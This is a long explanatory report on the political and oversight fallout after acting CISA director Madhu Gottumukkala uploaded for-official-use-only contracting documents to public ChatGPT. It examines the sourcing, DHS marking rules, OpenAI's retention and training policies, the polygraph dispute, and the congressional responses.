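# The political fallout from acting CISA director Madhu Gottumukkala's ChatGPT uploads

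## What Politico reported about the uploads

On January 27, 2026, Politico reported that Madhu Gottumukkala had uploaded sensitive government contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT the previous summer. Gottumukkala was then acting director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US government's civilian cyber defense agency. The documents were unclassified, but they bore a marking that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), CISA's parent department, uses for material it does not intend to release. Politico's reporter, John Sakellariadis, relied on four DHS officials who spoke anonymously. Most reactions came on or after January 28, and Gottumukkala lost the post on February 26. The timing alone does not show whether the article had much to do with that.

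CISA helps protect the networks of federal civilian agencies and works with the companies and local governments that run critical infrastructure such as power and water. It prepares for attackers including Russia and China, according to TechRepublic's *Trump's Acting Cyber Chief Allegedly Leaked Data to ChatGPT*, which retold the Politico story. Much of CISA's work is advising other organizations on how to keep their data safe, so a lapse by its own head was likely to attract more notice than the same lapse in another office.

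Gottumukkala worked in private-sector information technology for two decades before joining South Dakota's government in August 2024 as chief technology officer under Governor Kristi Noem. He became the state's chief information officer a month later. Noem then became secretary of homeland security, and in April 2025 she chose him as deputy director of CISA, as CyberScoop's *CISA gets new No. 2* reported. CISA said he had over 24 years of experience in information technology and a doctorate in information systems. Cybersecurity Dive noted that his background was in software engineering, not cybersecurity or homeland security. He started in mid-May 2025 and was also running the agency by the end of the month, because much of its leadership was leaving and the Senate had not confirmed a director.

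### The marking on the documents

The contracting files were marked "for official use only" (FOUO). DHS's *Safeguarding Sensitive But Unclassified (For Official Use Only) Information* (2004), the department's first directive on the label, defines FOUO as "unclassified information of a sensitive nature" that no statute or regulation already covers. The definition is limited to information whose unauthorized release could harm a person's privacy or welfare, the conduct of federal programs, or other programs "essential to the national interest". The Federation of American Scientists, which archives government secrecy documents, lists a revised directive that replaced this one in January 2005. A later DHS fact sheet, written to match the revision, keeps the definition almost word for word.

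The 2004 directive states that FOUO information is not classified. Classified information is a separate legal category, with three levels set by executive order (Confidential, Secret and Top Secret). People don't need a security clearance to read an FOUO document. They need only a "need-to-know", meaning that the person holding the document judges that they require it for official work. Staff may store FOUO material in a locked desk drawer and send it by ordinary email when encryption is impractical.

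The bar for applying the label is also low, since any DHS employee or contractor can mark a document FOUO if it falls into one of eleven categories. These range from information that someone could sell for profit to inventories of the department's computer systems and assessments of their weaknesses. A contracting document might belong to several categories or only to the least sensitive one, so the label alone is poor evidence of how much harm a leak could do.

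Staff should have handled the files under the directive, which bars them from passing FOUO information to unauthorized people in any form, posting it on a public website or sending it to a personal email account. Computer systems that store it must have government certification and accreditation. The 2004 text predates chatbots by many years and doesn't mention them, but its rules are hard to read as allowing an upload to a consumer service on a private company's servers. Permission to use ChatGPT at work would not by itself clear a particular document for upload.

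The directive also requires anyone who notices a leak to tell the document's originator and the local security official by the next working day. If the originator asks, a security official or another designated person investigates the incident's cause and effect and considers whether discipline is appropriate.

FOUO was already an outdated label by 2025. In a May 2008 memorandum, the president told agencies to adopt a single government-wide term, "controlled unclassified information". The Coast Guard, which is part of DHS, switched only in July 2026, according to *Coast Guard adopts 'CUI' framework to better protect sensitive information* (Barido, 2026).

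### Public ChatGPT and DHSChat

DHS had its own chatbot for nonpublic material. Boyce (2024), the head of the department's AI Corps, announced DHSChat in December 2024 in *DHS's Responsible Use of Generative AI Tools*. It used the same kind of AI as the commercial products but ran inside a secure DHS environment. It opened to about 19,000 headquarters staff and to pilot users in ten DHS operating agencies. Until then, DHS had let trained employees use tools like ChatGPT and Claude, but only with publicly available information. According to Politico, DHSChat differed in practice because DHS had configured it to keep questions and documents on federal networks.

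On June 25, 2025, the Coast Guard told its members that they could put For Official Use Only (FOUO) material into DHSChat and upload up to 20 documents at a time (Murray, 2025, *Coast Guard updates policy on using Generative AI tools*). It also ordered them to stop using commercial chatbots for work immediately, under a new DHS policy.

What a user types or uploads to public ChatGPT goes to OpenAI, which runs it. Politico wrote that OpenAI could then use such material to help answer other people's questions. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* explains that the company may train its models on individual users' content unless they opt out, but does not train on business customers' content by default. A stranger could see part of an uploaded document in an answer only if the document entered the training data and a later model reproduced some of it. Nobody has said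 publicly whether Gottumukkala's account had training switched off.

A second kind of exposure is that the files sit on a company's servers. OpenAI normally erases a deleted chat within 30 days, but in the summer of 2025 a court order in a lawsuit by The New York Times required it to keep consumer chats, even deleted ones, according to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025). The obligation ended on September 26, 2025, but OpenAI said the following month that it would keep storing a limited set of user data from April to September of that year, accessible only to a small legal and security team. Anything Gottumukkala uploaded to a consumer account that summer falls within those months, though it may or may not be in the stored set. Neither the training policy nor the court order is evidence that an outsider read the documents.

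### What the four officials said

The officials did not all make the same claims, and Politico was fairly careful to say how many of them supported each one.

Three of the four officials said that Gottumukkala asked CISA's Office of the Chief Information Officer for special access to ChatGPT soon after he arrived in May. DHS was then blocking the site for its other employees. Mediaite's *Trump's Cyber Chief Uploaded Sensitive Files To ChatGPT* also reported that he requested access because of the block. IBTimes UK's *Cyber Chief Madhu Gottumukkala Caught in ChatGPT Scandal* accused him in its headline of bypassing his own agency's security, but the article also reported that he sought authorization first. One official judged the request more harshly, telling Politico that he had "forced CISA's hand" and then abused the access, but Politico gave no account of any pressure he applied.

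All four officials said that he then uploaded the contracting documents, that some of the material bore the FOUO marking, and that none of it was classified. They also said that CISA's cybersecurity sensors flagged the uploads in August. These automated tools monitor for government material leaving federal networks, whether through theft or by accident. Only one official specified that there were several warnings in the first week of August alone.

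Cyber Security News' *CISA Chief Uploaded Sensitive Documents into Public ChatGPT* later dated the uploads to early August, but the officials had given that date for the alerts. The distinction matters because CISA, which confirmed that Gottumukkala had permission to use ChatGPT, told Politico that he last used it in mid-July.

After the alerts, senior people at DHS led an internal inquiry into whether the uploads had harmed government security, and Gottumukkala went over with them what he had put into ChatGPT, according to two of the four officials. Politico named Joseph Mazzara, then the department's acting general counsel, and Antoine McCord, its chief information officer, as participants, each on one official's account. Neither worked at CISA, whose security staff answered to Gottumukkala. Leaving the inquiry to that staff would have been awkward, though Politico did not give this as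 the reason the department led it.

All four officials said that in August Gottumukkala also met with CISA's chief information officer, Robert Costello, and its chief counsel, Spencer Fisher, to discuss the incident and the proper handling of FOUO material. Costello's office had received the request for access, and Politico reported that Gottumukkala had tried to oust him the week before the article appeared. Neither Costello nor Mazzara responded to Politico's requests for comment, and the outlet could not reach McCord or Fisher.

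Four people agreed on the uploads, the August alerts and the meetings at CISA, so those points have good support. CISA's confirmation of the permission also supports the start of the account. The DHS review is sourced to two people, and the first-week date to one. Politico published no alert log, uploaded file or review document that readers could check the account against. The officials asked for anonymity because they feared retribution. They may also have had grievances, since Politico had reported in December that DHS suspended at least six career employees after Gottumukkala failed a polygraph test. Grievances would not make four matching accounts false, but they are a reason to treat the officials' characterizations more warily than the dates and meetings.

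### What the article left open

Politico said it did not know what the DHS review had concluded. What the officials told Politico is consistent with a finding of either no harm or serious harm. One official said the possible penalties for mishandling FOUO material ranged from retraining or a formal warning to the loss of a security clearance, but the article did not say that Gottumukkala had received any.

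The article also didn't say why he wanted ChatGPT in particular, and none of the officials offered an explanation. He may have found DHSChat worse at the task, been used to ChatGPT from earlier jobs, or not had access to DHSChat when he made the request. According to the Coast Guard notice, DHSChat was newly available to everyone in that service in late June, more than a month after he joined CISA. The 2024 launch had reached only selected users outside headquarters.

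Politico did not say how many documents Gottumukkala uploaded, which contracts they concerned or what he asked ChatGPT to do with them. A draft statement of work for office services and a description of a federal network's defenses could both be marked FOUO, but exposing the second would do far more damage. It was also unclear whether the sensors had blocked any of the uploads or only recorded them, and whether anyone had asked OpenAI to delete the files. Nine days after publication, Senator Charles Grassley (2026), the Republican chairman of the Judiciary Committee, was still asking CISA for the documents, the findings of the review and the reason Gottumukkala had been allowed to use ChatGPT.

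### Timeline

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| Mid-May 2025 | Gottumukkala joins CISA as deputy director; by the end of the month he is also its acting director. |
| Soon afterward | He asks for special access to ChatGPT, according to three officials. |
| June 25, 2025 | The Coast Guard tells its members that new DHS policy bars commercial chatbots for work. |
| Mid-July 2025 | He uses ChatGPT for the last time, according to CISA. |
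| First week of August 2025 | CISA's sensors issue several warnings about the uploads, according to one official; all four place alerts in August. |
| August 2025 | He meets CISA's chief information officer and chief counsel, according to all four officials. |
| After the alerts | DHS reviews the possible harm, according to two officials. |
| January 27, 2026 | Politico publishes its report. |
| January 28, 2026 | The main wave of reactions begins. |
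| February 5, 2026 | Grassley writes to Gottumukkala and asks for answers by February 19. |
| February 26, 2026 | Gottumukkala's time as acting director ends, and Nick Andersen takes over. |

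## How CISA defended the uploads

Marci McCarthy, CISA's director of public affairs, responded to Politico in a short emailed statement. She confirmed that Gottumukkala had used ChatGPT and said he had permission. In the published excerpts, she did not deny that he had uploaded contracting documents or that some were marked FOUO, though this isn't an admission. Her statement conflicts with the officials' account only over a date.

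### The permission and its limits

McCarthy wrote that Gottumukkala "was granted permission to use ChatGPT with DHS controls in place", according to Hansen, a reporter at the government technology site MeriTalk. She added that he had used it under a temporary exception given to some employees, and that CISA blocks the site by default. Three of Politico's sources had also said he had requested special access. It is therefore fairly well established that he had some form of approval.

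McCarthy did not say what the approval covered. Permission to use the tool would not by itself have overridden the FOUO rules. Gottumukkala's best defense would be that whoever approved the exception had sensitive documents in mind and accepted the risk. CISA did not say this, though doing so could have settled much of the argument.

The phrase "DHS controls" is also vague. It could refer to an account with model training switched off, written instructions about what Gottumukkala could enter, or the sensors that later raised the alarm. Switching off training would keep the files out of future models but leave copies on OpenAI's servers. Written instructions would work only if he followed them, and a sensor that merely records uploads would not stop the material from leaving. If the controls were meant to keep FOUO documents out of ChatGPT, they failed, according to the officials' account.

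McCarthy called the use "short-term and limited". "Short-term" is plausible, since Gottumukkala had ChatGPT for about two months at most if he stopped in mid-July. It is harder to check whether the use was "limited", because CISA did not say how many sessions or documents were involved. Even light use would not rule out serious harm, because one sensitive file can do more damage than months of harmless questions.

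The claim that other employees had the same exception counts against a personal favor, but McCarthy did not say how many had it, or whether they got access before or after Gottumukkala asked. One official's complaint that Gottumukkala "forced CISA's hand" was unfair if he applied through an existing procedure like anyone else, but it looks better founded if CISA created the exception for him and then extended it to others. The exception must also have remained in force after a policy change, because DHS had barred commercial chatbots for work by late June. McCarthy called the exception "authorized" but did not say who authorized it.

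Finally, McCarthy said that CISA was "unwavering in its commitment to harnessing AI" and to delivering on an executive order by President Trump, which TechRepublic described as aimed at removing barriers to US leadership in AI. This remark has little bearing on whether the uploads were proper. The order may be a reason for CISA to use AI, but it doesn't explain the choice of a consumer chatbot over DHSChat, and McCarthy did not claim that it required anyone to use public ChatGPT.

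### The conflict over dates

McCarthy said that Gottumukkala last used ChatGPT in mid-July 2025. All four officials dated the security alerts to August, at least two weeks later, and one specified the first week.

McCarthy gave a date for Gottumukkala's last use of ChatGPT, while the officials gave one for the alerts. Her statement therefore doesn't disprove their timeline, although IBTimes UK wrote that it did. Hansen noted only that the two accounts differ, and the published evidence supports little more than that.

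Several explanations would fit:

- The alerts came late. The sensors may have recorded the uploads in July, with warnings following in August once a person or a program had gone through the logs. Both accounts would then be right, but CISA would have taken weeks to notice sensitive material leaving its own network.
- Gottumukkala kept using ChatGPT after mid-July. McCarthy said he "last used ChatGPT in mid-July 2025 under an authorized temporary exception", and a very literal reader could take this to mean only that his last *authorized* use was in mid-July. This reading is strained, and none of the officials is on record as saying that he continued after the exception ended.
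- Someone has a date wrong. The officials spoke to Politico about six months after the events, and CISA has not published the records behind its own date.

Network logs showing the time of each upload, or the history of the ChatGPT account, would probably show whether Gottumukkala used ChatGPT after the exception had lapsed, but neither is public. Such use would undercut the main point of CISA's defense. The timing has much less bearing on whether he uploaded FOUO files at all, which the statement did not address.

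### The DHS review and the possible penalties

According to TechRepublic, the review that followed the alerts examined whether the uploads had damaged government security and whether they had broken department policy. A finding of no damage would not have cleared Gottumukkala of breaking policy.

The 2004 directive requires staff to report incidents involving For Official Use Only (FOUO) information on DHS computer systems to the computer security response center of the agency concerned, as well as notifying the originator and the local security official. If the exposure could lead to physical injury or compromise an operation, staff must also alert DHS management immediately. When someone violates the rules, supervisors must take corrective action, which can include discipline.

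TechRepublic wrote that DHS policy calls for an investigation after such an exposure, but the 2004 directive requires one only when the office that produced the document asks for it. If the contracting files came from within CISA, that office answered to Gottumukkala. DHS also made the head of each of its agencies responsible for compliance there, and Gottumukkala led CISA in the summer of 2025. The directive would still allow a review led by DHS.

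The directive contains no scale of penalties, so the only source for the reported range, from retraining to loss of a security clearance, is one official who spoke to Politico. Retraining would have been a minor embarrassment for Gottumukkala, but losing his clearance, and with it his access to classified material, would probably have made it impossible for him to run an agency that defends against foreign intelligence services.

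CISA would not tell Ars Technica, a technology news site, whether the review had ended. Grassley later asked for an unredacted copy, and DHS does not appear to have published one since. Nothing public indicates whether the department ended the review without finding fault, imposed a penalty that it treats as a confidential personnel matter, or never finished it.

### Whether other users could see the files

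Mediaite overstated Politico's point that OpenAI could use uploads to help answer other people's questions, writing that public ChatGPT allows all uploaded material to be used in responses for its 700 million active users. According to OpenAI's help pages, when a user adds a file to a conversation, the content ChatGPT draws from it is visible only to that user and only in that conversation. A user can publish a conversation by creating a shared link, but nobody has suggested that Gottumukkala did so.

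The indirect route is through training. OpenAI's *Korea privacy policy*, updated on June 27, 2025, counts uploaded files as user content, like typed questions, so OpenAI could train on them too. This policy is for South Korea, but it includes disclosures for US states, so the American terms were probably very similar.

Training was on by default for free and Plus accounts, according to TechRadar's *Your ChatGPT data automatically trains its AI models*, but users could turn it off with a switch labeled "Improve the model for everyone". OpenAI says the choice applies only to new conversations, so switching training off after the August alerts would not have withdrawn a file uploaded in July. Under the current rules in OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, the company may train on an entire conversation if the user rates an answer with a thumbs up or down, even if the user has opted out.

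Temporary Chat was a safer option. It keeps conversations out of the user's history, and OpenAI does not train on them and normally keeps them for no more than 30 days. If "DHS controls" meant that someone had turned training off before Gottumukkala started, OpenAI would not have trained on his uploads, and CISA could easily have answered the most alarming part of the coverage.

Suppose instead that training was on. In an overview of its privacy measures from August 2025, OpenAI (2025) described several steps that would still stand between the document and a stranger:

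1. Before using conversations for training, OpenAI separates them from the accounts they came from and filters out identifying information.
2. A tool called Privacy Filter looks for personal details such as names, phone numbers and email addresses in the training data and masks them.
3. After the initial training, OpenAI trains the model further so that it is less likely to repeat passages from its training data.

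The first two steps are designed for personal information, so they might remove a contracting officer's phone number but leave a price, a delivery schedule or a description of equipment. The third is more relevant here, though OpenAI says only that it reduces the problem. Language models are also more likely to reproduce text that recurs many times in their training data, and an unpublished contracting document might appear only once. A stranger would have to happen to ask a question that led the model to reproduce it, and would have little way of knowing that the answer was genuine.

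So another user could conceivably have received a fragment of one of the files, but this is unlikely, and Mediaite's version is wrong. The more certain exposure was to OpenAI. Its policy allowed it to share user content with outside companies that provided hosting, customer support and safety monitoring under its instructions. Hackers could also break into OpenAI, which Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, called "one of the most targeted organizations in the world" in *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025). An upload can also break the FOUO rules even if no stranger reads the document.

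### Whether anyone could have deleted them

In the summer of 2025, a court order in The New York Times's copyright lawsuit stopped OpenAI from erasing most users' deleted chats after 30 days, as it usually did.

The Times and other news publishers had argued that people who used ChatGPT to get around paywalls might delete those chats, destroying evidence. In January 2025, the magistrate judge, Ona T. Wang, refused to make OpenAI keep everything. But on May 13 she ordered the company to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even when a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law required it (Wang, 2025, *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*).

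OpenAI (2025) objected the next day in a letter to Wang, pointing out that its users' conversations included sensitive personal information, business data and "internal government documents". Wang declined to reconsider, and on June 26 District Judge Sidney Stein rejected a further challenge, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reported. The order was therefore in force in mid-July, when CISA says Gottumukkala stopped using ChatGPT, and in August, when the alerts came.

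The order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, but not the Enterprise and Edu versions sold to large organizations and universities. If Gottumukkala had an ordinary personal account, as the phrase "public version" suggests, the order applied to him. Even if he or a DHS official had deleted the conversations after the alerts, OpenAI would have had to keep a copy.

That copy probably still existed when Politico published its article. OpenAI's duty to save newly deleted chats ended on September 26, but the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), filed on October 9, required the company to keep the data it had already set aside by then. The order exempted data from requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom, and gave no date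 on which OpenAI could destroy the rest.

The order may not have preserved the uploaded files themselves. In a June 3 court filing, OpenAI (2025) said its steps so far had preserved "text prompts and outputs", but did not mention attachments. OpenAI might therefore have erased a deleted PDF on the usual schedule while keeping the conversation about it. If ChatGPT had summarized or rewritten the document, its answers would still contain much of the substance.

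If nobody deleted the conversations that summer, the order did not affect them. They would have stayed in the account like any other saved chat, and OpenAI would have handled a deletion request after September 26 as usual. Grassley later asked whether anyone had contacted OpenAI about removing the documents, and CISA has not answered publicly. OpenAI's current *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* exempts chats from the 30-day deletion limit if the company has already removed identifying details and separated them from the user's account. OpenAI does this before it uses conversations for training, so deleting a chat may not withdraw material already prepared for a model.

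In November 2025, OpenAI was resisting the publishers' most publicized demand in the lawsuit, a request for 20 million user conversations. That request did not expose Gottumukkala's chats to the publishers' lawyers, because the sample ran from December 2022 to November 2024 and ended months before he joined CISA.

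## How House Democrats responded

House Democrats were questioning whether Gottumukkala should lead CISA five weeks before Politico reported the ChatGPT uploads. They were complaining about a lie-detector test he had reportedly failed in July 2025 and DHS's decision to suspend the staff who had arranged it. Bennie Thompson of Mississippi, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, therefore already had a low opinion of him when the uploads became public.

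### The polygraph dispute

In the summer of 2025, Gottumukkala asked to see intelligence that another agency had shared with CISA. It belonged to a controlled access program, a category for especially sensitive intelligence. That agency let CISA employees see it only if they had a need to know and passed a counterintelligence polygraph, which includes questions about topics such as spying.

Most of the story comes from a Politico article published on December 21, 2025. According to Fox News, Politico interviewed 12 current and former cybersecurity officials, including several Trump appointees, and granted them all anonymity. House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2025) retold the events in a letter to Noem two days later. CISA employees told Gottumukkala about the polygraph requirement and that earlier leaders had not sought access to the material because they didn't need it for their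 jobs. A senior CISA official turned down his first request because he had no urgent need-to-know. His second request was approved on the condition that he pass the polygraph, which he failed.

There is fairly good evidence that Gottumukkala failed a polygraph, but this doesn't prove that he lied, since nervousness can produce the same readings. Government Executive's *Democrats press CISA's acting chief over major staffing cuts* (2026) reported that the trade publication Nextgov/FCW had confirmed the failure with people familiar with the matter, though some of them may also have spoken to Politico.

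DHS replied that Gottumukkala "did not fail a sanctioned polygraph", which does not rule out that he failed an unsanctioned one. The department also called the test "unsanctioned" and "misleading", according to Axios' *CISA acting director shifted to new role at DHS* (2026). But DHS punished the staff over whether the other agency required a polygraph, which is a separate question from whether anyone at DHS had authorized this one.

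On August 1, 2025, DHS suspended six career employees' access to classified information, accusing them of "providing false information" to Gottumukkala about the polygraph requirement. It put them on administrative leave on August 4. One source later told Politico that the first ChatGPT alerts came the same week. If so, DHS learned of Gottumukkala's uploads just as it was starting to investigate employees for misleading him, though nothing public connects the two matters.

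DHS dropped the investigation in March 2026, after Gottumukkala had lost his post. Two officials told Nextgov/FCW about the decision, and one said DHS had cleared the staff (*DHS drops investigation into former acting CISA chief’s failed polygraph exam*, 2026). A DHS spokesperson confirmed only that the investigation had concluded and that the department had handled the matter internally. The article counted seven staff, one more than in the December letter, and said it was unclear whether all of them would return to CISA.

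If DHS did clear them, its claim that they had invented or misdescribed the requirement looks weak. But the department has not published its findings, and it closed the case around the time the Senate confirmed Markwayne Mullin as Noem's successor, so the new leadership may simply have wanted to end the dispute.

On March 13, 2026, five House Democrats claimed that Gottumukkala had failed a second polygraph, in a letter asking the inspectors general of DHS and the intelligence community to investigate (Office of Rep. James Walkinshaw, 2026). The letter cites Politico's December article for both failures. But the claim of a second failure came from one of the suspended employees, who had told committee staff about it, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers seek watchdog probe into former acting CISA chief’s polygraph failures* (2026). Because it rests on one person with a strong personal interest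 in the dispute, the second failure is much less certain than the first.

Democrats also changed their position on whether Gottumukkala should have asked for access. In December they wrote that he had persisted in seeking information "he did not need-to-know", but in March they wrote that as acting director he had a "bona fide need" for it. Eric Swalwell of California signed both letters. The March position makes Gottumukkala's request legitimate, so the remaining complaint is about how he and DHS behaved after the test.

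### The December letter and the January hearing

Thompson, Swalwell (ranking member of the cybersecurity subcommittee) and James Himes of Connecticut (ranking member of the House Intelligence Committee) signed the letter of December 23, 2025. They demanded that Noem provide a briefing by January 9, 2026, and remove any derogatory information about the dispute from the six employees' personnel records. They wrote that Gottumukkala's persistence and the failed test "raise serious questions about his fitness to lead CISA".

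The three also criticized Noem. They accused DHS of routinely using polygraphs to find out which employees had given journalists embarrassing information, and argued that it therefore had little basis for objecting to an ordinary counterintelligence test.

It isn't clear whether DHS gave the briefing. If it did, Thompson was not satisfied, because he asked Gottumukkala at a public Homeland Security Committee hearing on January 21 whether he had failed the test.

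"I do not accept the premise of that characterization," Gottumukkala replied, according to Government Executive, and he declined to discuss test results or clearances in an open session. He seems to have given a second reason for not saying more, because in MeriTalk's version of the reply he also rejected the premise but said DHS was still handling the matter through its own process.

MeriTalk described Gottumukkala's answer as a denial that he had failed the test. The quoted words don't amount to that, since he did not say that he had passed or that there had been no test. He could have rejected the "premise" just because DHS considered the test unsanctioned. Thompson told him that people in such a sensitive area should "pass the standard test" and said he would pursue the matter later.

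Much of the hearing was about staffing. Thompson entered into the record a chart showing that CISA had shrunk from 3,387 employees before Trump's inauguration to 2,389 in mid-December, according to CyberScoop's *Lawmakers probe CISA leader over staffing decisions* (2026). James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat, asked repeatedly whether CISA had analyzed how many people it needed, and eventually told Gottumukkala, "You've managed to answer none of my questions."

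Republicans were friendlier, but not uniformly supportive. Andy Ogles, who chaired the cybersecurity subcommittee, praised Gottumukkala for "doing more with less". The committee's chairman, Andrew Garbarino of New York, told reporters he hoped DHS would finish the polygraph investigation, then about six months old. He also said it was "probably a good thing" that someone had stopped the attempt to remove Costello, CISA's chief information officer. Politico had not yet linked Costello's office to the ChatGPT request.

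### Thompson's statement on the uploads

Thompson responded to the ChatGPT report by pointing to the polygraph. Hansen quoted him as saying of Gottumukkala, "At best, he's in over his head, if not unfit to lead." Thompson also said Noem and "her minions" were "taking a wrecking ball to DHS's credibility and must be stopped".

There is some basis for linking the polygraph episode to the uploads. In both, anonymous officials described a newly arrived leader who asked for access that most employees didn't have, and both raised doubts about his judgment with sensitive information. But the polygraph result doesn't show what was in the uploaded files or whether the uploads did any harm. Nor does it rebut the strongest point in CISA's defense, that Gottumukkala had permission to use ChatGPT. The evidence connecting Noem to the uploads is even weaker. She had chosen him for CISA, but none of Politico's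 sources said that she approved his use of ChatGPT or knew about it at the time.

Thompson's statement criticized Gottumukkala and Noem, and the uploads were his latest reason for doing so. In the passage Hansen quoted, he did not ask for the documents, the findings of the DHS review, or the name of whoever had approved the exception. Senator Grassley asked for those things the following week. When DHS moved Gottumukkala out of the post a month later, Thompson said he had made his concerns clear "time and again".

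### The February 11 hearing

Gottumukkala appeared before a House Appropriations subcommittee on February 11, 15 days after Politico's article. Nobody asked him about ChatGPT or the polygraph, and he didn't bring up either, according to CQ Congressional Transcripts' *House Appropriations Subcommittee on Homeland Security Holds Hearing on Potential DHS Shutdown* (2026).

DHS was about to run out of money that Friday. Gottumukkala's written statement, *Testimony of Madhu Gottumukkala* (2026), covered only how a shutdown would affect CISA, which planned to keep 888 of its 2,341 employees working. Members also pressed him on other subjects. The Republican chairman, Mark Amodei of Nevada, gave CISA until Friday evening to hand over a reorganization plan the subcommittee had requested long before. John Rutherford, a Florida Republican, told the agency to "get your act together". Gottumukkala answered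 that CISA had not started any reorganization affecting its core legal duties.

Five Democrats spoke, but the only question to Gottumukkala came from Henry Cuellar of Texas, who asked the whole panel about staff sent to help with immigration enforcement. Gottumukkala said that DHS had reassigned about 70 CISA employees over the past year, including a "handful" to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). In January he had told the Homeland Security Committee that no employees had been transferred to immigration work during his time at CISA. Both answers can be true only if the entire handful had left before he arrived in May 2025, but Government Executive had reported that DHS was still reassigning staff after that.

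The other Democrats spent most of their time on Noem, ICE and disaster relief. Federal immigration agents had killed two US citizens in Minneapolis in January, and Democrats were refusing to fund ICE without reforms. Lauren Underwood of Illinois said her only question was for Noem, who wasn't there. The upload of some contracting documents to a chatbot was a minor matter by comparison. The subcommittee's members also had less reason to follow up on Thompson's complaints, because they set budgets while his committee oversees DHS policy. Amodei allowed members to submit further questions in writing, and the transcript would not show whether any of those were about the uploads.

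### The GitHub exposure in May

Thompson's committee had another CISA security lapse to deal with three months later. On May 18, 2026, the journalist Brian Krebs reported that an employee of Nightwing, a CISA contractor, had kept agency passwords and cloud access keys in a public repository on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The repository, called "Private-CISA", dated from November 2025, when Gottumukkala was still in charge. This lapse was probably more dangerous than the ChatGPT uploads, because a working key could let an attacker in, while a contracting document might only give an attacker useful information about the government. Some of the keys continued to work for 48 hours after CISA learned of the problem.

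The next day, Thompson and Delia Ramirez of Illinois, by then the top Democrat on the cybersecurity subcommittee, wrote to the new acting director, Nick Andersen. They demanded a briefing "as soon as possible" on how the exposure happened, its security consequences, the repairs, and what CISA had done about the contractor's personnel (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026). They also asked how CISA would watch for similar leaks.

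In their letter, Thompson and Ramirez were severe about the lapse but fairly gentle with Andersen. They did not question his fitness for the job, acknowledged that he was trying to hire 300 people, and wrote that they were "committed to working with you" to put CISA back on track. They blamed the loss of nearly 1,000 employees, previous leaders at DHS and CISA, and what they called the administration's indifference to security.

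Some of the difference in tone is easy to explain. A contractor's employee had created the repository, while Gottumukkala had reportedly uploaded the ChatGPT files himself. Andersen had been in charge for less than three months and had not been in a polygraph dispute. Still, it is odd that the letter does not mention ChatGPT, because Thompson and Ramirez were arguing that CISA had a "diminished security culture" and uploads by its former acting director would have been a natural example. They may have left the uploads out because they wanted Andersen's cooperation, or because the uploads no longer seemed important compared with exposed passwords.

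Senator Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, also sent Andersen a dozen questions that day (KrebsOnSecurity, 2026), and Grassley (2026) wrote to CISA on June 11. Government Executive's *Reported exposure of federal cybersecurity agency login data prompts Hill scrutiny* (2026) reported that CISA would not discuss the letters publicly but said it responds to members directly. Any briefing may therefore have taken place in private.

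### What the minority could compel

Thompson and his colleagues wrote "we demand" in both the December and the May letters, but they had no power to enforce either demand. A House committee issues subpoenas by majority vote or through its chair, and in 2026 Republicans held both the majority and the chair. The chair also decides when to hold hearings and whom to invite.

As the minority, Democrats could get a hearing only when the chairman also wanted one. On January 14, Thompson wrote to Garbarino about the need for oversight of ICE, and the next day Garbarino's staff invited the agency's acting head to testify, as Thompson (2026) recounted in a later letter. Democrats on the Appropriations subcommittee asked for witnesses from ICE and Customs and Border Protection for February 11 but didn't get them. Amodei said he had decided to leave out Noem and the two agencies. In *Hearing Statement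 of Ranking Member Bennie G. Thompson (D-MS)* (2026), his opening remarks on January 21, Thompson complained that Republicans had called fewer administration witnesses than in the first year of any recent administration.

Once a witness appears, minority members can question them in public, as Thompson did on the polygraph. The witness can decline to answer, and a member then needs the majority's help to take the matter further. Minority members can also ask outside investigators for help, as Walkinshaw's group did with the inspectors general in March. *House Democrats ask GAO to study CISA workforce cuts* (Geller, 2026) reports that in August 2026, five Democrats on the Homeland Security Committee asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to study the cuts at CISA. These offices can often get documents that a minority member cannot, but the members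 who request an investigation don't control its scope or length.

The effect of public pressure is harder to measure. When DHS cleared the suspended staff, Thompson and Swalwell said that they had demanded this three months earlier. Their December letter came close to doing so. It asked for clean personnel records but did not explicitly ask DHS to reinstate the employees. The letter and the departures of Noem and Gottumukkala may each have contributed to the outcome.

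Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. *Democrats' midterm sweep puts CISA cuts, intelligence disputes under scrutiny* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that Thompson has promised that House Democrats will investigate how the Trump administration has used DHS. *What Democratic control of Congress means for cybersecurity* (Starks, 2026) predicts aggressive oversight of CISA's budget cuts. With a majority, Democrats on the committee could subpoena the DHS review of the uploads and the logs behind it, though DHS could resist in court. They would also have to decide whether the files are worth that effort almost a year after Gottumukkala left the post.

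## What Senator Grassley asked CISA

On February 5, 2026, nine days after Politico's article, Senator Charles Grassley of Iowa sent Gottumukkala a letter with eight questions and asked for answers by February 19. Grassley, a Republican, chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee. Grassley (2026) wrote that protecting sensitive information "starts at the top", but did not call Gottumukkala unfit or suggest that he resign. As of early December 2026, no reply appears to be public.

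Everything Grassley wrote about the uploads came from Politico, which he cited in his footnotes, so his letter is not independent evidence that they happened. He did not mention the FOUO marking or the polygraph dispute.

### The eight questions

Grassley first asked Gottumukkala to say whether each of Politico's allegations was true. CISA had not publicly confirmed or denied that he uploaded contracting documents, and answering each allegation would have made it hard not to do one or the other. None of Grassley's other seven questions mentions the August security alerts, so this one is the most likely to draw an answer about them.

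Grassley's second question was why Gottumukkala sought permission to use ChatGPT and on what basis CISA granted it. The public record has very little on either. Bloomberg Law's *Cyber Chief's ChatGPT Use Reveals 'Shadow AI' Risks* (2026) reported CISA's statement that he had used ChatGPT for work, so this was apparently not private use on a government computer. CISA did not say what the work was or why DHSChat was inadequate for it.

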